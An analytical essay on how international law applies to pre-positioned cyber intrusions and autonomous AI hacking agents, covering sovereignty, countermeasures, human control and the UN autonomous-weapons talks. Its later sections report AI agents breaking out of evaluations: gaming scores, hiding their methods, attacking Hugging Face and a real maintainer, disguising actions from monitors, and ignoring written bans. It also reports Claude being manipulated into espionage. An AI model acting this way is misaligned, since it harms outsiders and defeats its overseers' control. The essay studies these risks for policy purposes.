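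State B's reaction could complicate the last row. Suppose it finds the implant on day 100 and stops military trains for two days to search for more. Schmitt raises a similar problem with hackers whose theft of vaccine research causes laboratories to shut down while staff check the data. He argues that a violation of sovereignty does not require intent, so State A could be responsible for the stoppage even though it only wanted to stay hidden. State A would not have committed coercive intervention, which does require intent.

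Finding the implant before day 190 would not by itself give State B the right to use force. The payload is not armed until day 200, so until then State A has only the option of using it later, and State B can delete the code it has found. The outbreak of war on day 190 changes which rules apply from then on, but it does not make an earlier breach lawful.

### Applying the rules to Volt Typhoon

US agencies believe Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state. If so, under the French and African reading, China violated US sovereignty when the group first got in, and the breach continues wherever it still has access. The United States could then take countermeasures to make China withdraw. Under most other Western governments' reading, access without harmful effects is not a breach, so the United States could not take countermeasures.

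The length of the operation also matters, because a state can breach a rule only while the rule binds it. If customary law came to ban mere entry during the group's five or more years of access, an entry completed in the first year would remain lawful, but continued access would become unlawful from the day the new rule became binding.

There is no public evidence that China has used this access to demand anything, so the access is not coercive intervention. It does not seem to be an imminent armed attack either, because nobody has reported a destructive payload or a decision to use one. That assessment could change quickly if, for example, the United States could not find all the group's points of access and learned that the group had orders to cut the power on a particular date.

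In practice, the United States has relied on sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers. It can use these without showing that an intrusion violated international law, because such sanctions are usually retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Kurosaki criticises these measures for penalising intrusions afterwards and not giving allies a shared legal basis for stronger action.

### Why states that pre-position may prefer silence

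A government that declared Volt Typhoon's access unlawful would also condemn similar access by its own agencies. Kurosaki describes this as a trade-off between protection from other states' intrusions and freedom to carry out one's own. Britain's position protects the work of its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Japan requires harmful effects before it finds a violation, which gives it room for the "access and neutralization measures" that its new cyber defence law allows on foreign systems.

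States also have a practical reason to enter early. Chung points out that the flaw that lets operators in may be repaired at any time, so a state that waits for war may have no way in. A clear ban on peacetime entry would therefore deprive capable states of much of their wartime capability.

Recent official statements mostly avoid the issue. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was transforming cyber attack and defence within months, but according to Kurosaki they did not mention the legal basis for a response. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* interprets states' silence as a sign that they disagree and are reluctant to limit their own operations. Silence alone does not prove this, since governments may also be unsure of the law or unwilling to reveal what they have found. But it would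 explain why the states with the most to lose from a ban have been the least willing to endorse one.

Kurosaki thinks AI may change how states weigh a rule against entry. A spy who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, takes a valuable capability without damaging any computer. An intruder who corrupts a model's training data can leave hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger occurs, much like a logic bomb. States that consider an intrusion unlawful only if it has harmful effects may have no legal complaint in the first case, and in the second they may be unable to prove one until the behaviour appears. The United States and Britain now treat AI systems as strategic assets, so they have more reason to want such a rule, but neither had adopted one by July 2026.

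### When the defender's software responds by itself

A state may defend its own networks automatically. If State B's software blocks a connection, isolates a computer or deletes an implant, it acts only on State B's territory and will not normally violate anyone's sovereignty. Legal problems arise when the software carries out a "hack-back", entering a foreign system to disable the source of an intrusion.

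Suppose State B's software detects the implant's first message on day 60 and wipes the receiving server within a second. Nobody has yet established who controls the server. It may belong to the software supplier, or to a clinic in a fourth country whose computers State A has taken over. Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has committed a wrongful act. State B has not established which state is responsible or, in the view of many governments, that a wrongful act has occurred.

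If State B is wrong, it will probably be responsible. The International Law Commission said that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts agreed. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake. Schmitt sides with the majority and argues that a state with less control over an operation should bear more of the risk. This is surely fairer than leaving the clinic's country to bear the harm from State B's choice to respond without checking.

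The law allows states to take some countermeasures quickly. A state must normally call on the other side to stop, and give notice, before it takes countermeasures, but the Commission made an exception for urgent ones. France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States have all said that notice is unnecessary in some situations, such as when it would reveal a sensitive capability or let the other side prepare. Attribution is much harder to automate. Stroppa accepts that software can help trace an intrusion to a particular machine, but connecting the machine to a government often takes intelligence from outside the network and a judgement about how reliable that intelligence is.

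The plea of necessity avoids this problem because a state can rely on it without knowing who is responsible. It can justify some harm to an innocent country. But the response must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A dormant implant that State B can delete will not meet this test, but a payload that is about to open a dam might. The responding software would still have to detect the danger and identify what depends on the server it is about to disable.

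An automatic response in self-defence would be the most dangerous kind, since the software would have to determine whether an armed attack was under way and how much force was needed. Schmitt calls these difficulties "dilemmas of fact, not law", because the same rules apply whether a person or a program responds. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja agrees that the legal issues are not new, but warns that a wrong assessment by the software could escalate a conflict. Stroppa doubts that current software could make these judgements lawfully without people, and would limit automatic responses abroad to cautious retorsion.

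Some defenders might want to plant their response in advance. In Margulies's hypothetical, the state of Arcadia places malware in Pacifica's networks to strike back if Pacifica attacks. Arcadia could not call the planting a countermeasure, because Pacifica has not yet done anything wrong. On the French view, Arcadia would be committing the first breach, and Pacifica could respond with countermeasures. If Pacifica had also automated its response, its software might treat the discovery of Arcadia's malware as the start of an attack.

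## Human control when the software chooses its own steps

An operator who works by hand can enter a network and look around before deciding what to do next, but one who releases software to work by itself has to decide beforehand what it may do in situations nobody has seen yet. How much control that operator keeps depends on the instructions and on how well anyone can foresee what the software will do with them.

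### What people decide at release

Suppose that on day 60 State A sends an AI agent, instead of an implant that waits for commands, into State B's military rail network. Somebody has to give the agent a goal. If the goal is to disable two particular signalling servers, the agent only has to work out how to reach them. If the goal is to stop military trains, the agent also has to choose what to disable, and it might pick the power supply, the radio system or the timetable database.

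The release order also has to specify which systems the agent may damage and which it may only pass through. It has to list the permitted actions, because an agent that can only copy files and stop a service is much less dangerous than one that can also erase data or copy itself to other machines. The order needs an end date and conditions for stopping early, such as a ceasefire, a loss of contact, or signs that a hospital shares the network.

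The software decides whatever the order leaves open. A programmer who writes a script has written every step it can take, but an AI agent breaks its goal into smaller ones as it works. It may choose one that nobody considered, such as stealing a password from a maintenance company that also services civilian trains, and still be following its order.

Developers also choose the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the passwords it starts with, and these choices may not appear in the order. A commander could sign a carefully limited order without knowing that the agent can do far more than the order allows.

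### Autonomy as a way of exercising control

The legal scholar Tim McFarland sees autonomy as a way of exercising control rather than the absence of it. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) adopts McFarland's definition, under which a system is autonomous if it has an "intent", meaning an encoded goal or task, and can act in its environment to further that goal. People supply the goal, so a system that follows it faithfully is carrying out their decision.

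Stuxnet fits this view well. Its makers could not reach it inside the Natanz plant, but its built-in checks confined the known damage to the equipment they had chosen. A tired operator with live access to an unfamiliar network might have controlled the outcome less well.

The main objection is that setting a goal gives people little control if they cannot foresee how the system will pursue it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it does not know the specific target, time or place of the strike. It argues that the law requires the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and able to limit them. Jensen accepts that a system can meet McFarland's definition and still operate without constant, "or even decisive", human control.

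AI agents make this objection stronger. A script does the same thing under the same conditions, so most of the uncertainty is about the network. An agent may take different steps on two runs against the same machine. It may also react to text it finds there, which a defender could have planted to mislead it.

People can still be in control without foreseeing every step. A commander who sends out a patrol seldom knows which path it will take. But soldiers have legal duties and can refuse an unlawful order, whereas software has no duties, so the commander cannot count on it to make up for a bad instruction. A reasonable test is whether the people who release the software can say beforehand which systems it could damage, and how badly. If they can, McFarland's view holds even when the software takes a route they did not expect. Otherwise, they do not control the result, even though they chose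 the goal.

### Limits on weapons, applied to networks

In a report for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and colleagues propose three kinds of control. People can limit how a weapon is used, by restricting its targets, task, duration, area and effects and by providing a way to switch it off. They can control the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise the weapon and step in when necessary. Boulanin and colleagues argue that these measures suit both current and future weapons because they are not tied to a particular technology.

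The Israeli Harpy NG, a weapon Jensen mentions, is a drone that circles over an area people have designated and attacks enemy radars that match set parameters. It can stay in the air for up to nine hours, so its fuel limits how long it can operate and how far it can go, even if its users set no limits. Software has no fuel, so somebody has to program every such limit.

Limits on the type of target carry over best to software. Software can often read a machine's exact model, version and settings, which is more than a drone can learn about a vehicle from the air. Industroyer2 was very narrow in this respect because it had the addresses of eight devices written into it. But these details identify the equipment, not its use. A radar that behaves like an air defence radar is almost certainly military, while the same model of controller may run a barracks, a bakery or a water plant.

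In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks. Applied to networks, this rule would exclude many of the computers that armed forces most want to target, because these are civilian objects that become lawful targets only through their use. A dedicated military signalling system might qualify, but a commercial railway that sometimes carries troops would not. The rule is strict, but it makes sense where software can identify a machine but cannot determine how it is being used.

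Limits on the task are easier to write than to enforce. Developers can give an agent tools that stop a service but cannot delete anything, but once the agent has administrator rights on a machine, it may find other tools there that can delete things. Limits on effects have a further weakness, because the harm depends on what else relies on the machine. Stopping a server for an hour may do little harm, but it can endanger patients if a hospital laboratory needs that server to identify blood samples.

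A time limit works as long as every copy of the software has a reliable clock and obeys it. It does less to restrict how much the software does, since an agent can act on thousands of machines within an hour. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, therefore also calls for states to limit the number of engagements. Such a limit works for a drone with one warhead, but if copies of a program cannot communicate, they cannot keep a shared count, and a limit of ten engagements becomes ten for each copy.

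A limit on area is the hardest to carry over to software. A list of network addresses, the obvious equivalent, can go out of date because a provider can reassign an address to a new customer the next day. A company can also move a server to another country without changing the server's name. Many organisations use the same reserved address ranges internally, so a signalling computer in State B's railway may have the same address as a hospital scanner. Ownership is no more stable, because a defence contractor can sell a data centre to a chain of clinics while an agent is working in it.

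It would be better to define the area by facts that the agent can check on each machine, such as a security certificate issued by State B's defence ministry, and to have the agent check them again just before it acts. Even this fails if a contractor has copied the certificate onto civilian machines. Unlike a drone, which can fly over a village without touching it, an agent usually has to use or break into machines on its way to the area, and these may belong to people who have nothing to do with the war.

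An armed force mostly cannot control the environment in which its software operates, because the defender owns the network and can change it at any time. The force can choose to use a drone over open sea, and the nearest equivalent for software is a closed military network. But outsiders may overestimate how closed a network is, as attackers showed when they got from a Polish wind farm to a heating plant.

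An officer can supervise the software during the slow stages of an operation, if it can report back without being detected. It may explore a network for months, which gives the officer time to read its reports and change its instructions. The final stage may take only seconds, which is too short for this. The officer also sees only what the software reports, and people tend to trust a machine's recommendations (automation bias). The draft by the GGE on LAWS asks states to counter this bias.

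### Which choices need a person

The ICRC, Britain and Jensen disagree about where human judgement is required. Jensen quotes ICRC and British statements from 2019 that still describe the main alternatives.

The ICRC focuses on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. It holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make the judgements the law requires about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that any AI involved must be designed and used so that they can. Its position explicitly covers AI in cyber weapons and in systems that only advise a commander.

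This emphasizes the choices that matter most legally, but those choices are hard to isolate on a network. An agent may choose hundreds of machines to enter before it chooses one to disable. Under most readings, only the last choice is part of an attack, but the earlier ones still affect who gets hurt. The ICRC's approach can account for that harm, since planners must count foreseeable damage along the way, but only if they know enough about the agent's route to foresee the damage.

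Britain considers it insufficient to focus on particular functions, and argues that human control comes from "the cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" over the whole life of a weapon, from development to operation. This suits software because people exercise much of their control before release, when they choose the model, test it, train the operators and write the order. But all of these safeguards can work properly even if nobody has looked at the target network recently. Britain has also used its general position to argue against new rules, saying in 2019 that nobody had produced clear evidence that existing law was inadequate.

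Jensen argues that both sides should ask whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully, not how much a person takes part. He reads the rules on precautions as requiring that someone or something complete an analysis, and argues that autonomous systems may in future do this as well as people or better. He also quotes Kurosaki, who considers the law's focus on humans a product of history that could change.

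This argument has some merit, since software that checks every machine for signs of medical use before acting would protect civilians better than an officer who checks none. But Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the experts' draft confirms that the law of armed conflict binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. Jensen could accept this and reply that people meet their duty by choosing a system that does the analysis well.

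The disagreement then comes down to whether commanders can know that the software judges civilian harm reliably. Tattersall and Copeland's doubts about algorithms that weigh civilian harm date from 2021, and AI has advanced so much since then that those doubts are now weak evidence about what software can do. But a commander who relies on software for that judgement needs test results from networks like the target, and none are publicly known. Until such results exist, the ICRC's position is the safer one for any attack that could realistically harm civilians.

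### The US directive leaves out cyber

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the department develops and fields them. The 2012 version excluded autonomous cyber systems, and Vignard attributes that exclusion to urgency rather than principle.

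The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and that version was still current in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The new version also leaves out autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Urgency does not easily explain the omission, because the department had had ten years to address them.

The exclusion has a large effect because many cyber tools might otherwise have come under the directive. In the annotated text published by Scharre (2023), the directive applies to everything from a weapon's design to its employment, and to non-kinetic as well as kinetic force. The law of armed conflict and the services' own legal reviews still apply to these tools, but the directive does not require anyone to design them to leave room for human judgement, or senior officials to confirm that this has been done.

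A bill in the U.S. Congress has a definition that is broader in one respect. It covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention, so a system that only selected targets could qualify. It would still have to be a weapon system, and whether code can be a weapon is disputed.

### Whether the UN text covers software

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the protocol on mines and booby traps. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible future instrument.

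The group's December 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a working combination of "one or more weapons and technological components" that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator taking part in those tasks. The draft does not mention cyber operations or software without a physical weapon. A system can qualify even if it is used only to damage objects, so the word "lethal" does not exclude a tool that wrecks signalling equipment.

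The group changed the wording before adopting it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do. If software counts at all, this test would help to cover an agent that its operators call a mapping tool but that can also destroy what it maps.

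In den Bosch also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular military formation, and a category from which the system makes its own selection. A system that selects from a category still fits the description, which implies that a system people have confined to a specific group may not. State A's position would therefore depend on whether it gave its agent the serial numbers of two servers or allowed the agent to attack any signalling server in the network.

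Whether software alone can qualify depends mainly on how the word "weapons" is read. Austria, which counts software among the means of warfare, could argue that a destructive payload is the weapon and the agent is the technological component. Biller and Schmitt argue that code is never a weapon, and on that view software alone would not qualify.

Most delegates to the talks seem to have had physical weapons in mind. When states set up the group in 2016, they mentioned cyber operations as a source of risk "in relation to" autonomous weapons, which more likely refers to the hacking of such weapons than to their use for hacking. A field manual presented to delegates in March 2026 contains scenarios for air, land and sea, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. Software with no physical weapon is therefore probably outside the text, although the December wording does not expressly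 exclude it.

Including it would have had limited effect in any case, because other states, notably Russia and the United States, had the text weakened. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what disappeared:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
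- ethical considerations
- all international law other than the law of armed conflict

Each loss matters for cyber operations. Predictability makes a release order a form of control, and much of that control comes from design. The text, with its scope narrowed to the law of armed conflict, would also offer State B little during the 130 days before war begins. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing duties.

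Some of the substance survived. The agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgement, along with measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to in den Bosch in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. This weakens one of Jensen's arguments, made in 2020, that states had not accepted any need for human involvement. They have now accepted at least a general need.

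States do not agree on what human control involves. Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase. It added that the text leaves room for autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has already authorised. That is a fair description of a release order. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

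### What the November conference decided

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

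Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to look for them elsewhere. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

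The delay at least leaves open whether cyber capabilities will count as autonomous weapons. The December draft allowed for later changes to its description of these weapons, including the exclusion of certain types, so states could still use the next two years to name software or rule it out. They have no other obvious forum for this. SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI, and neither clearly covers an agent that breaks into networks.

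### The railway with an agent in charge

In the worked timeline, letting an agent choose its route and timing from day 60 removes people from the two decisions that mattered most.

| Day | With an implant under operators' control | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Operators place the implant and begin to study the network | Operators release the agent, knowing whose network it is but little about its layout |
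| 190 | War begins, and commanders decide whether to go ahead | War begins, and the agent continues unless someone stops it |
| 200 | A commander has the payload armed, using 140 days of reconnaissance | The agent arms the payload on machines it has selected |
| 230 | An operator triggers the payload, or a preset date or condition does | The agent triggers the payload |

With the implant, the last human decision made with knowledge of the target comes on day 230 if a person gives the command, or on day 200 if a date or condition starts the payload. With the agent, it comes on day 60, 170 days before the effect and 130 days before the war. The people who release the agent know the target only as a network, and nobody makes a later decision knowing which machines the payload will hit.

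Those people also make their decision in peacetime, when no attack in the legal sense is under way. The rules on attacks will apply once there is a war, but the judgement they require may by then be more than four months old. If State A cannot contact the agent after day 190, it has in effect decided on day 60 that nothing it might learn about the railway would change its mind.

If the agent can still communicate with its operators, the last human decision can come later. Suppose the agent reports on day 195 that it has selected two signalling servers and plans to disable them on day 230. A commander who reads and understands the report and lets the agent continue has made a decision with knowledge of the target, even without sending a command. This is not true if the report arrives among 4,000 others and the commander never opens it. State A could avoid doubt about whether a person made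 the decision by leaving the exploration to the agent and requiring a person to approve the arming. It could hardly claim that it lacked time for this approval after 140 days of preparation.

The three positions lead to different assessments of the same operation. Under the ICRC's approach, State A needs a person's judgement on day 200 or 230, or limits on day 60 tight enough to make the effects foreseeable. Under the British approach, the legal review on day 1, the testing and the operators' training would count in State A's favour. Jensen would ask how good the agent's analysis was on day 230. If refugees started using the trains on day 215 and the agent detected this and did not go ahead, it would have done better than a commander who relied on an old map.

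The hospital in State C is a harder case for all of them, because the harm there may result from a step that nobody thought of as choosing a target. If the agent copied itself to a supplier's server to avoid being deleted, that step served only to protect its access. Whether the copying was allowed depends on the terms of the release order, and the people who wrote the order on day 60 may have been thinking only about trains.

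## What AI agents have done after release

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its model Claude to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The report describes in unusual detail which decisions people kept when AI agents did most of the work.

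### Which decisions the hackers kept

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, far too many for anyone to check each one. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, according to a shorter post Anthropic published with the report. They made four main kinds of decision.

| Stage | What the AI had already done | What a person decided |
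|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | Which organisation to target |
| Before exploitation | Mapped the network, found a flaw, and written and tested code to exploit it | Whether to go ahead |
| Before moving further in | Collected passwords and other credentials | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
| Before taking data out | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | What to take and keep |

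Operators made these decisions in minutes. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, the AI spent two to six hours on a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the results.

Ten minutes may be enough if the AI's summary is accurate, but Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. Such errors mostly waste spies' time, but a commander who approved an attack based on a similar summary could disable the wrong machine.

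The AI also took some important steps between approvals. In the database example, it created a hidden user account for later access before the operator reviewed anything. Anthropic found signs that the hackers later passed their continuing access to other teams. If a rule counted a capability as deployed once an intruder secured lasting access, the AI would have met that condition by itself, and the people who later used the access might not know how it was obtained.

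The hackers also hid the nature of the operation from Claude. They told it that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. An agent without full information about an operation cannot assess whether it is lawful, so its operators have to make that judgement themselves.

Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so the hackers may have made other decisions elsewhere. Even so, the campaign shows that people can keep the main decisions and still hand nearly all the work to an AI agent. The unattended intrusions that Google reported in November 2026 show that people can hand over the main decisions too.

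### Army Cyber Command's agents

US Army Cyber Command gives its AI agents the same work roles as people. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten, to build agents that work as developers, data engineers and exploitation analysts, among other roles. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* describes agents that search the Defense Department's network every day and others that play the attacker in exercises. By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team (a unit that defends networks) made up of agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents train and work in an isolated environment before they move into the Army's network.

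At US Army Cyber Command, staff watch AI agents do routine tasks, and an internal governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, told a conference in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

But Ceder also reports that the agents checked in with the human team daily, which sounds more like supervision than approval of each act. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, an agent does about three months of one officer's work between check-ins. That may be fine for an agent that sorts network records, but it would be a lot of work to leave unreviewed if the agent were choosing what to disable.

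The board's approvals would move the last human decision even earlier, because the board would be approving a kind of work for agents to do unsupervised, possibly before anyone has picked a target. Eubank has said that the command intends to reduce the guardrails gradually as the agents learn. He has also said that no agent has strayed so far, but no outside body is known to have checked. In public, the command has mostly described defending its own networks, where it can usually find and undo mistakes. It also uses AI to attack networks, but has said much less about how people supervise that.

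The Army's practice may not reflect what happens elsewhere in US Cyber Command, the joint command for military cyber operations. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command's request for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort rose from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027. Projects are scattered across the organisation, and one official said that everyone was doing their own "home brew" version. With spending growing this fast and nobody clearly in charge of it, units could easily end up with different rules on what an agent may do alone.

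### How far ECHOTRIBBLE has got

Army Cyber Command's ECHOTRIBBLE programme is for mainly offensive agents that navigate networks and "neutralize" targets. It seems to call for much less supervision than Eubank described. According to a public web page about the programme, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*).

By late October 2026 no contract for the programme had been announced. Companies had submitted 65 white papers, and five companies presented their ideas between 6 and 8 October. On 8 October the Army's technology centre and a partner organisation chose one bid. They did not name the company but said a statement of work and a contract would follow. Slides from a June event listed a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. If the work takes six months and could not begin without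 a contract, the prototype is more likely to arrive in spring 2027.

Eubank's statement and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents can therefore both be accurate, because the command may not yet have an ECHOTRIBBLE agent for anyone to supervise. They will be harder to reconcile once it has one. The tool is supposed to work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, so it may be unable to get approval for its actions. In one example on the slides, the software starts from one laptop, searches the local network for other devices, and produces versions of itself that can run on an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows computer. Unless the operators had listed those devices beforehand, the software would be choosing where to go next.

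The machine learning professor David Krueger told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems had already knowingly attacked unintended targets. Krueger founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, so he is not a neutral observer. But by the time he spoke, two tests in July 2026 had provided good evidence of such attacks.

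### Two tests that reached real systems

Both cases were researchers' evaluations of how well AI models can hack, not military operations. Nobody had told the agents to attack the outside systems they targeted.

The larger one took place at OpenAI, which began running tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises on 7 and 8 July. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a code as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way, which the designers had not intended.

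OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. On 11 July agents began to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and about 700 eventually took part. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises so that they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began soon joined in.

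The attack did not serve the agents' purpose. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce the correct codes without solving the tasks. Their instructions, which were meant to keep them to one approach, had said that other approaches would fail. The agents therefore assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the codes, and they looked for ways to hide their method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the codes would have been accepted.

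These findings have some limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators wrote that they had noted any removals important to their conclusions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the other evaluation. It gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs in total. It left internet access open and had the filters that normally block hacking switched off, to measure what the models could do at their best. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

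In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

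AISI had set up some of the runs incorrectly, so the task appeared impossible to the agent within the rules. This explains only some of the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs they could have completed within them. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction.

### When the agents were deployed

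In both tests, a software engineer would say an agent was deployed when staff started its run. Starting the run was also the last human decision that shaped what that agent did. At OpenAI, the break-in began three to four days after the first runs started. Staff started more runs on 10 and 11 July, and many of the new agents joined the others, but the decision to start those runs was not about Hugging Face.

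No person chose Hugging Face or the software project as a target. Stuxnet's makers also gave up control at release, but they had written the target into the code, and in the espionage campaign people named each organisation before the AI began. Both tests have a clear deployment date if deployment means the last human decision, but if it means a decision to use a capability against someone in particular, only the agents made that decision.

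This can happen even when people are present. AISI's staff could have looked at any run in progress, but they had no monitoring designed for that purpose. Their chance to intervene was therefore of little use until their general security system raised the alarm about one agent's network traffic.

Agents can also take direction from other agents. At OpenAI, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of these passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the first agent. An order that carefully limits what each agent may do could fail to account for this, because an agent may treat another agent's request as a new instruction.

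### How far this applies to armed forces

These results may not apply directly to military agents, because an armed force would probably write stricter orders than AISI did, give its agents fewer tools, and deny them open internet access. It may also use different models. Eubank told DefenseScoop that his command had avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

In simulated tests, some models try to deliver malicious code to outsiders far more often than others. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried this in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 8 per cent or fewer, including two that never did.

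The low figures offer only limited reassurance. Newer Anthropic models seldom attacked, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested for good behaviour, so they might act differently in a real operation. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model with the same tendencies might get past. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89 per cent of its runs the model concluded that the results it was getting were fabricated.

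Järviniemi and colleagues also tested how effective written limits are. They replayed the software project incident in a simulation and edited the notes that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work. They made 16 additions to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, but the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

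An explicit ban therefore helped a great deal, while giving the model facts from which it could have inferred the ban did not help at all. This suggests that a release order should state prohibitions outright and not rely on the agent to infer them. A ban in the original order might also work better than one in the agent's notes. But three in 25 is a high failure rate for anything that can do damage. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent agents would ignore the ban is about 72 per cent. The sample is too small for that figure to be reliable, but anyone releasing agents in large groups should expect some to break a rule that most follow.

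Military use would also share some of the conditions that caused trouble in the tests. An offensive agent must run without the filters that block hacking. It may well face an impossible task, because defenders repair flaws and replace machines without telling the attacker. The people who release it can also be wrong about where it is running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident occurred in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

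Supervisors might find misconduct harder to spot in a military operation than the evaluators did. The investigators at OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning and found only small trials, but about 7 per cent of the records contained actions that agents had disguised. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor evidence, that its target was part of the exercise, so a monitor that relied on its reasoning could see nothing wrong. An officer reading an agent's report that a clinic's server is really a military one would have the same problem, and probably much less evidence to check the report against.

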